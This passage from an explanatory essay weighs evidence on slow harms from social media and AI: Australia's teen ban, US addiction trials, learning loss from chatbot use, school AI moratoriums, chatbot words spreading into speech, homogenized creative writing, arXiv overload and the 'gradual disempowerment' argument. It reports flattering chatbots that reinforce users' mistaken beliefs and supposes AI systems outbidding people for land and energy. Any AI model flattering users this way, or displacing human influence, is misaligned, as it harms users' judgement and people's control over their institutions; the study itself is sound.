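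Counts of closed accounts make the ban look more successful. The regulator reported that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts within three months, according to Social Media Today. Meta's own count for the first year is 1.5 million, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. But one child may have several accounts, some long abandoned, and can often open another. Before the law began, Bilston and colleagues surveyed social media users and found that three quarters meant to keep using it, about half of them by keeping an account.

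The Australian government has responded by trying to strengthen enforcement. A bill introduced in June 2026 would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube for breaking the law (Hutchinson 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). The country's highest court heard challenges to the law in November and could still strike it down (McGuirk 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

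Other governments have acted without waiting for results from Australia. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have all moved towards similar laws, Xinhua reports, and the European Parliament called for age limits in November 2025. Better evidence should come from the Australian regulator's twelve-month survey, scheduled for November and December 2026, and another a year later, with larger samples than the first follow-up. An independent review must begin within two years of the law's start.

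### The American trials

In the United States, thousands of families, school districts and local governments are suing social media companies, claiming that they deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. In March 2026, in the first of these cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

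Since then the companies have mostly paid to avoid verdicts. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) recounts. The second Los Angeles trial concerned two teenagers who said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube settled beforehand, Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection had begun, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, followed on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). (A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerned privacy and hate speech, not harm to teenagers.)

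The lawsuits do not resolve the scientific question. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether careless design contributed to one woman's injuries. The design could have done so even if social media had no effect on the average teenager, and the jury could have found for Meta even if social media were slightly harming millions of others. A settlement shows only that a company preferred paying to the risk of losing. The lawsuits have been more useful as a source of documents, including those on Meta's abandoned study.

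### From feeds to chatbots

Jiao and colleagues objected to testing chatbots one reply at a time. The same objection applies to social media, since moderators who check single posts will miss a harm that comes from seeing thousands of acceptable ones. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) build on that comparison in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, where they imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Over many sympathetic replies, the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation. Li, Jiang and Liu call the underestimation of such harms "trajectory neglect" and blame it on tests of single answers and on the attention people give to vivid catastrophes.

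They give three reasons why this kind of harm is hard to see. First, it happens without a striking event. Anyone can copy a chatbot's dangerous answer and show it to others, but someone who slowly loses confidence in their own judgement has no such record to show. Second, its cause is hard to establish. A user who grows lonelier while talking to a chatbot may be lonelier because of it, may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. This problem has kept Haidt and Odgers from agreeing about social media. Third, it is hard to measure. Testers can score an answer against a fixed rule, but to study a change in a person they must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. Even then, an average may hide harm to one group, while a search through many groups may turn up an apparent harm by chance.

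Li and colleagues think chatbots could influence people more closely than feeds do. A feed mostly selects from what others have posted and learns from clicks and pauses, whereas people tell a chatbot directly what they fear and want. The chatbot can then tailor its reply and revise it if the user objects. If the chatbot has a memory, a mistaken assumption can shape its advice a week later. People may also consult the same assistant about work, relationships and shopping. These conversations are private, so outsiders see even less of them than of feeds.

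They present this as a hypothesis. Repetition can also teach and comfort people, and they say research on social media can suggest what to measure but cannot prove that chatbots have the same effects. The direct evidence they cite is limited and mixed. In one study, three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company. In a four-week trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, the kind of chatbot and conversation people were assigned made no significant difference. Those who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have talked to it more.

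## AI use and people's own thinking skills

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list or a satnav. Chatbots have extended it to essays, equations and arguments, tasks that schools use to teach people to think. Many researchers worry that people who routinely let AI do this work will lose their skills, or never acquire them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with it, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted minutes or days.

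### Losing a skill and never gaining it

A student who asks a chatbot to solve a problem gets the answer in seconds but misses a little practice. If this happens often enough, the student's skill may weaken, because people forget what they do not use. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that handing work to AI may also make people give up sooner. Someone used to instant answers may come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder and the chatbot becomes more tempting. People who rarely struggle through a problem also may not find out what they can manage, and may abandon problems they could have solved.

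Researchers use the word "deskilling" both for an experienced doctor who gets worse at reading scans and for a trainee who never learns to read them. Yuhe Ke and colleagues, in a 2026 article on medical education, call the trainee's case "never-skilling". It is much harder to detect because the trainee has no earlier record. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's results this year with those from before AI arrived, but researchers need a comparison group trained without AI to tell what the trainee would otherwise have learned.

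Never-skilling also affects a whole profession slowly. Suppose careers last 40 years, so 2.5% of members retire each year, and every newcomer is 20% less skilled than the person they replace. After ten years the profession's average skill has fallen by only 5%, and its older members can still catch the newcomers' mistakes.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept that narrow deskilling, such as slower mental arithmetic among people with calculators, may be a minor loss if the tool is reliable. They worry more about broad deskilling in reasoning, writing and judgement. One reason is that language models still make mistakes in these areas, though this becomes less of a concern as the models improve. The other is that people use these skills for nearly everything else, including deciding whether to trust a chatbot's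 answers, and this concern remains however accurate the models become.

### Three experiments on losing AI help

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments. In one, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5, while a control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had already given the assistant the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

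Much of that gap may be an artefact. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude people who could not do fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test with the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI. If the two groups were equally able at the start, the AI group still contained about 44 people whom a fair test would have removed. If those 44 solved one in ten of the final problems, the rest of the AI group averaged about 72%, almost the same as the controls.

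Liu and colleagues recognised this flaw and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone took a short test before the AI group got its assistant, and the team used that test to decide whom to exclude, dropping 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so both groups had the same kind of interruption. People who had lost AI solved 71% of the final problems, and controls solved 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The six-point loss is a much better estimate of the effect than the earlier 17 points.

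The loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the controls. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that asking for hints is safe. The 12% who said they had not used it worked alone, as the controls did, yet solved 89%, 12 points more. They must therefore have differed from the average control in skill or determination. The short test had shown no significant difference between any of these groups, perhaps because its three problems were easy. The same kind of hidden difference could explain part of the answer-seekers' poor result.

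In the remaining experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group used AI for five questions, then got 76% of the last three right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. This suggests that the problem is not limited to fractions, but the final analysis included only 168 people, so the true effect could be small or large.

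It is more plausible that the controls got better at fractions than that the AI users forgot them in a quarter of an hour. The controls had practised on 11 or 12 problems of increasing difficulty and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many of the AI users had copied answers. If so, the experiments are closer to never-skilling than to the loss of a skill. Annoyance at losing the assistant may also have contributed, especially as nobody earned more for a correct answer. Missed practice could add up over years, but annoyance probably would not.

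### Evidence from classrooms, clinics and brain recordings

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some with only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On an exam without AI, the tutor group did about as well as the students who had practised without it, but the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower.

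The tutor was meant to give hints and withhold answers, but teachers had also given it guidance on each problem, so the experiment cannot show which change made the difference. The result is still often quoted as evidence that good design prevents the harm. The students took the exam soon after practising, so the experiment also cannot show whether the 17% loss would have lasted until the end of term.

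The most worrying evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Unlike the experiments on fractions, a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) covered experienced doctors doing their real work, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

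The study's main weakness is that every centre used AI, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could have caused the decline. The study covered 1,443 patients and measured a six-point fall, but allowing for chance alone, the plausible range is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they were used to having AI assistance. That would still be dangerous for patients, but a hospital could probably correct it faster than a true loss of skill.

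Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. Any tool that does part of a task should reduce the brain's effort during that task, so this result alone is not a sign of damage, although news reports treated it as one. Only the last session could show a lasting effect, because ChatGPT users then wrote unaided and people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part in that session, far too few to establish whether there was such an effect.

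Surveys have also found that heavy users of AI tend to do worse on measures of critical thinking. As with depression and social media, the causation could run in either direction, since people who dislike hard thinking have more reason to use a chatbot.

### The case for benefit

AI can also explain things, and a patient, well-timed explanation may teach more than an hour of being stuck. The most careful summary of the evidence is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education. ("K-12" means American schooling from about age 5 to 18.) The review, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found 52 papers, in a collection of 1,686, that met its standard for strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 met the standard. Five of those 32 tested AI tools for students in American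 schools.

Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it produced work for them, though neither use had consistent effects. In a trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar technical subject with AI did better on tests taken without it than those who used ordinary resources, both immediately and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays lost their advantage when they had to write without it.

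In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better afterwards than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. Bastani's result would suggest the opposite. Teachers supplied the guidance for Bastani's tutor, while AI generated it in this trial. Walker and colleagues suggest that the substance of the guidance may also matter, but say it is still unclear which features of a tool matter most.

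After ChatGPT's release, American students in one online mathematics course spent less time on practice problems that they could paste into a chatbot as text than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Because the same students did both kinds of problem, a general decline in effort or ability cannot explain the study's result. Something else might have changed the relative difficulty of the two kinds, but this is some of the best evidence from outside a laboratory that missed practice weakens skills.

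Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, notes that even the promising uses almost all came with caveats. More enthusiastic summaries deserve suspicion. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) of AI in education. The audit found that all 39 were positive and that they had serious flaws. Students' impressions are also a poor guide, because in several trials students preferred learning with AI but didn't learn more.

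Like the worrying results, these hopeful ones don't show a lasting effect. The longest follow-ups that Walker and colleagues cite for gains among American students came a week after the lesson. In the earlier edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) criticized research built on single 20-minute sessions.

### From fifteen minutes to twenty years

Short-term losses cannot simply be multiplied. If each session with AI cost people six points, as in the repeated fractions experiment, the average score would fall from 77% to below zero after 13 sessions. A more realistic calculation treats skill like a substance that builds up in the body. Practice adds to it, and forgetting removes a share of it each year. If a person gains p units a year from practice and forgets a fraction d of what they have, their skill eventually levels off at

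S = p / d

Suppose AI permanently takes over 30% of a person's practice, and their skill ends up 30% lower as a result. An adult who already has the skill would lose it slowly. If people forget 10% a year, the adult would have lost about 3% after one year and 19% after ten, so a one-year study could easily miss the decline. A child starting from nothing would be 30% behind a child who learns without AI from the beginning, but nobody would notice without comparing the two, because the first child would still be improving every year.

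The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that short effects add up only if the missed learning lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and say they do not know whether the effect persists for hours or days. If it disappears overnight, the harm does not accumulate from one day to the next. People must also keep offloading the same skill and not make up the practice elsewhere. A student who copies homework but then prepares for a supervised exam may lose very little.

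The equation also assumes that every hour of practice is equally useful, but the hundredth fraction problem probably teaches much less than the tenth, so losing 30% of the practice might reduce skill by far less than 30%. Better explanations could make the remaining practice more productive, and students might spend the time they save on something harder. But if Liu and colleagues are right that each use makes the next more tempting, the share of practice lost would grow each year. Skills also build on each other, so a child who never masters fractions may be unable to learn algebra at all.

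It is hard to say which of these forces is stronger. The experiments give good reason to expect that students who copy answers learn less from that piece of work, but very little reason to expect any particular loss of ability at age 30.

The models are also changing faster than researchers can study them. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns that a tool may look different by the time researchers publish findings about it. Bastani's students used GPT-4, and Liu's volunteers used GPT-5 a few years later. The mathematics course gave a clear comparison only because students could not easily paste a graph into a chatbot, and newer models can read a graph from a photograph. Children born in 1950 and 1965 breathed the same poison from leaded petrol in different amounts, whereas two children born 15 years apart who both use AI may have had almost entirely different experiences of it.

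Changes in AI products make long studies less informative, since a result published in 2040 will describe products that no longer exist. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording what a child asks the AI to do, such as give a hint, write a first draft or complete the whole assignment, rather than which chatbot the child uses. These categories should still apply when today's products are gone.

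### A cohort study that could answer the question

Liu and colleagues call for experiments that follow people's unaided performance over many sessions. To learn how AI affects a generation's thinking skills, researchers would need to follow several cohorts of children, starting before most of them use AI regularly. Following one group from age 6 to 18 takes 12 years, but researchers could cover the same ages in four years by following three groups at once, starting at ages 6, 10 and 14. They would then have to assume that today's 6-year-olds will, at 10, resemble today's 10-year-olds, and AI makes that doubtful. It would therefore be best to report results after four years and continue following the children.

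Every year, the children would take supervised tests of reading, writing and mathematics without AI. Some questions should come from school tests set before 2022, so that researchers can compare the children with earlier cohorts who never had chatbots. The tests should also include a hard puzzle, to measure how long children persist, and something that chatbots cannot do for a child, such as playing an instrument. If musical skill fell as much as writing did, the cause would probably be something other than AI.

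Comparing heavy and light users would run into the same difficulty as with social media, because families choose how much their children use AI. The study should assign whole schools at random to different rules, such as free use of chatbots, use only as a tutor, or no AI in lessons and homework. Assigning whole schools would also show effects on classmates and teaching that a trial on individual children would miss. Some children in the schools without AI would use it at home, much as Kehoe's supposedly unexposed workers had breathed in lead, so researchers would need records of actual use from all the groups. Some parents and teachers might refuse to take part, as METR's programmers did.

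If such a study began in autumn 2027, researchers could know by the end of 2028 whether a year of heavy offloading leaves children behind and whether the gap lasts through a summer holiday. Those results alone would answer the question Liu and colleagues left open. Results for the full age range would be available in about 2031, and the youngest children would reach 18 in 2039. Effects on their careers would take another decade or more to measure.

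### New York and Los Angeles restrict AI

The two largest American school districts have set up something like an experiment. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI from preschool to eighth grade (about age 14). It covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's pupils (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may try approved tools. The same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year block on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

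New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits children of this age, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (transcript in NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). He was asking for proof of benefit before use, which is close to what Hamilton and Henderson wanted for leaded petrol. Because few good studies cover American schoolchildren, the lack of such proof is a defensible reason for a pause, but it is not evidence that AI was harming them.

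In principle, researchers could compare test scores in New York City with those in other cities in the state, before and after the city's moratorium on AI in teaching below 9th grade. The state had banned smartphones in schools the year before, as Gould (2026) recounts in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, but that ban applied to the other cities too. A bigger problem is that New York City limited screen time in the same grades at the same time. If reading scores rise, researchers won't be able to tell whether less AI or less time on laptops was responsible.

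The change in exposure may be small as well. Both districts control what happens in school, but much of the copying that worries teachers happens at home. Generative AI is now part of ordinary software, including Google's search results, and Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that schools may find it impossible to switch off completely. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with the AI summaries above their search results, though they can hardly avoid reading them. Australia's age limit for social media has already shown that a ban may do little to change what children do.

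New York also lacks a baseline for how much AI its schools were using. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials have admitted they have little hard data on this, though they say they are disabling AI features in 38 programs. If few young children were using AI in class, the moratorium could have almost no effect even if AI were very harmful.

A year is also short, and the policy may not last. Both districts banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release and were moving towards allowing it by the following summer. In New York, a coalition of parents, teachers, students and others is due to recommend future rules in April 2027, before the first school year under the moratorium ends.

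Allowing AI back into schools could be more informative than removing it. If either district decides to allow it again, it could do so a few schools at a time, in an order chosen by lottery. This would be a randomised version of Facebook's staged rollout at American colleges. So far, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools has promised only a "limited evaluation plan", and only for the high school pilots. In one of these, students will use a reading and writing tool for 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a school year.

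## AI's effects on culture and institutions

Tests of individuals can show how AI affects their skills, but AI may also affect people who never use it. They pick up phrases from colleagues who use it, read stories written with a chatbot's help, and depend on institutions that have to handle AI output. Researchers have measured small parts of this, such as changes in spoken vocabulary and in how similar people's writing is. The much larger claim that people could slowly lose influence over their economies and governments still rests mostly on argument rather than measurement.

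### Machine culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution explain changes in ideas, habits and words by three processes. People come up with variants (variation), learn them from one another (transmission), and keep some while dropping others (selection). In 2023 the computational social scientist Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed that machines now take part in all three, and called the result "machine culture". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their proposal this way: AI systems invent new strategies, chatbots pass on existing knowledge, and recommender systems change whom people learn from. Human preferences also shape how these machines develop, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out.

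The usual example of AI's effect on culture is the 37th move of a game played by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, which it had found by playing against itself. Human players have since studied such moves, and there is evidence that their play has improved.

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. They had 1,155 people play a game of ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each link. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, so few were likely to find this strategy.

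Researchers set up 30 populations, each with five "generations" of eight players. Players in later generations saw the scores of five predecessors, chose one, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were computer programs. Among the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the programs, and in nine of those populations people were still using it in the last generation.

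AI can add to a culture as well as narrow it. Brinkmann and colleagues think this requires a discovery that people would rarely make themselves but can learn and recognise as better. Their game made improvements easy to recognise by showing everyone's scores, but a new way of writing a novel or running a school has no score. They also point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, has not yet given biologists new intuitions that they could use without it.

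### Chatbot words in human speech

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the word "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. This was poor evidence that people's own language had changed, because a scientist can paste in a sentence containing "delve" without ever saying the word. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) makes the same point about finding words typical of AI in any text. Unscripted speech is better evidence because people choose the words themselves.

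In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared about 11 million words from science and technology podcasts before 2022 with about 11 million from after 2022. They looked for 34 words that chatbots overuse and found 20. On a weighted average, use of these 20 words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. Fourteen of the 20 words rose and six fell, including "realm", a well-known chatbot word, which fell significantly. "Align" rose, but podcasters were also talking more about aligning AI with human values.

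Part of the increase may have another explanation. The team took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast, but the later episodes of Lex Fridman's long interview show contained many more words. The show's share of the total grew from about 21% to 31%, so the average partly reflects how people talk on it. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open because many of the words they studied were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

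*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), deals with that objection better. The current version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026, which the team screened for unscripted conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose combined use had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the control (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

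The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, but sports podcasts showed none. That is roughly what we would expect if ChatGPT caused the increase and people in science and technology were the most exposed to its writing. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common and eight became less common. The team also repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found no comparable change. A steady trend already under way would probably have shown up at those dates too.

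The program that screened out scripted episodes was only about 90% accurate, so some AI-written scripts may have got through. But Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment without scripts, in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

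People also pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, so the experiment does not show that chatbots are unusually influential. It also does not show whether the new habit lasts more than a few minutes. Chatbots differ from human partners mainly in that millions of people talk to the same few systems.

The changes in speech are tiny in absolute terms. In Anderson's data, "delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra "delve" for every 80 hours of talk. They can also reverse. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its control, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in a sample covering all subjects. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had changed its models to use it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common.

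This is good evidence that people can pick up a habit from chatbots without noticing. Yakura and colleagues reasonably ask whether ways of thinking could spread the same way, but that is a much bigger claim. Adopting a new opinion can be harder than saying "mug" instead of "cup", because the opinion may conflict with things a person already believes. Even the spread of words will become harder to study. For about 18 months most users talked to one model with unusual word preferences, but people now use many models, and GPT-5's preference for "delve" is much weaker.

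### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on AI and variety, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Access to five ideas raised ratings by 8.1% for novelty and by 9% for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

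To compare the stories, Doshi and Hauser used software that represents each text as a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by 100:

similarity = 100 × (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. The often-quoted figures of 10.7% and 8.9% are these changes as a share of the 8.1-point gap between the least and most typical stories written without AI, not percentage increases in similarity.

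Doshi and Hauser compare writing stories with AI to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, but if everyone uses it, readers get a narrower range of stories.

Later experiments have mostly found the same loss of variety, some a larger one. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI assistance reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI was less distinctive than about 80% of people without it. The margin of error is wide (0.40 to 1.33), and the six experiments came from only four studies. The most extreme result in *AI and jobs* (2025) is that only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

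One explanation is that Doshi and Hauser generated all their GPT-4 ideas from the same kind of prompt, which made the ideas alike. In a modified replication, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) had the AI write as ten different characters, including a comedy-loving technology enthusiast from the Caribbean. The resulting plots were more varied, and people who used them wrote stories that were no more alike than those of people working alone. The loss of variety is therefore probably avoidable, but with only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the original one.

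People also probably don't vary their prompts this much when left to themselves. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes two trials in which people could use AI freely. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a camera. The AI's first drafts were strikingly similar, and many of the stories began with some version of "I woke up". People then edited heavily, which restored much of the variety, but on 19 of 28 comparisons the finished AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unassisted ones.

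Some participants earned a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with AI, the originality bonus led to clearly more varied camera pitches, though still less varied than those of people working alone. It made no significant difference to the variety of the stories. Employers and publishers might therefore reduce the loss of variety by rewarding originality. More experience with AI may not help, because the most experienced users tended to keep more of its text, although this is only a correlation.

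In at least one good experiment, the trial with 211 undergraduates described in the previous section, essays written with access to AI were no more alike than those written without access (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Only about 70% of the students with access used it, mostly to have concepts explained. Students working on the same topic were also given the same introductory reading and one of two essay questions, which may have made even the unassisted essays quite similar.

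For a slow harm, the most important question is whether people's ideas stay alike after they stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports that students who had used ChatGPT lost their creative advantage once it was withdrawn, but their ideas were still unusually alike 30 days after the experiment. If that is right, AI affects how people think even after they stop using it. But the study had only 61 students, and nobody should rely on it until it has been repeated with a larger group.

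Sameness matters most where people keep the best ideas and discard the rest, as in science. If 100 people each have an idea, and the ideas' quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best idea will typically score about 75. If AI raises the average to 53 but cuts the standard deviation to 8, most people's ideas improve, but the best one typically scores only about 73. None of these experiments shows that AI narrows the range of quality this way, since ideas with similar content can still vary in quality.

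*AI and jobs* also cites a study of 67.9 million research papers published between 1980 and 2024 as evidence that scientists who use AI benefit individually while the range of topics their field studies narrows. The study mostly covers older kinds of AI, and scientists may choose AI methods because they already work on popular topics with plenty of data.

### Strain on a scientific archive

The clearest measurement of pressure on an institution comes from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026).

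AI has made papers much faster to write, but checking them has not sped up as much. If submissions double and the number of moderators stays the same, moderators have half as much time for each paper. It is hard to say how much AI has increased submissions to the preprint server arXiv, because they had been growing for decades and AI research is itself a booming field. The increase is not necessarily harmful, since some of the extra papers will be good work that scientists would otherwise not have had time to write up.

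Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The cap stops one person from posting ten papers a month, but total submissions can still rise if ten thousand people each post one more than before. About 20,000 people posting two papers each could produce September's total without breaking the rule, and most scientists write far fewer than that.

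Still, arXiv acted less than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is fast compared with the response to leaded petrol. The moderators could see the problem in their own queue, which probably helped. A gradual loss of variety in what scientists study would not be visible there.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people reliably only because they need people, and that AI could end this need. ArXiv, for example, needs scientists, who write its papers and could take them elsewhere.

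Their argument begins with two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers educated and reasonably content, and businesses need customers with money to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have made up around 60% of it for over a century.

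This premise is plausible, but it may overstate how much institutions must need people in order to serve them. Governments in rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, though it was one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that strong institutions can go on serving people whose labour they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both cases still depend on most adults working, and nobody has seen a society in which most adults don't.

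The next premise is that AI will remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI could compete in nearly all mental work, which would leave workers far fewer alternatives. This could happen even if no company wants it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to rivals that do not. Young people who expect AI to do a job may also stop training for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI. People then have less deliberate control too, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work.

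People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. If the economy triples in size while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, workers as a group earn 50% more than before but have much less influence over what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

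Finally, they argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, and keeps them company, it can affect what they think is normal and what they vote for. A government that tried to protect workers would therefore face pressure from the companies it was trying to restrain.

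Reinforcement does not always lead to a runaway loss. Let s be an initial loss of people's economic influence. Suppose that each unit lost in the economy costs them a units of political influence, and each unit of political influence lost costs them another b units in the economy. If ab is less than 1, the economic loss eventually adds up to

s / (1 − ab)

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the final loss is only 25% larger than the initial one. If ab is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until nothing is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that a and b are above zero, but their conclusion holds only if they are large, and nobody has measured either.

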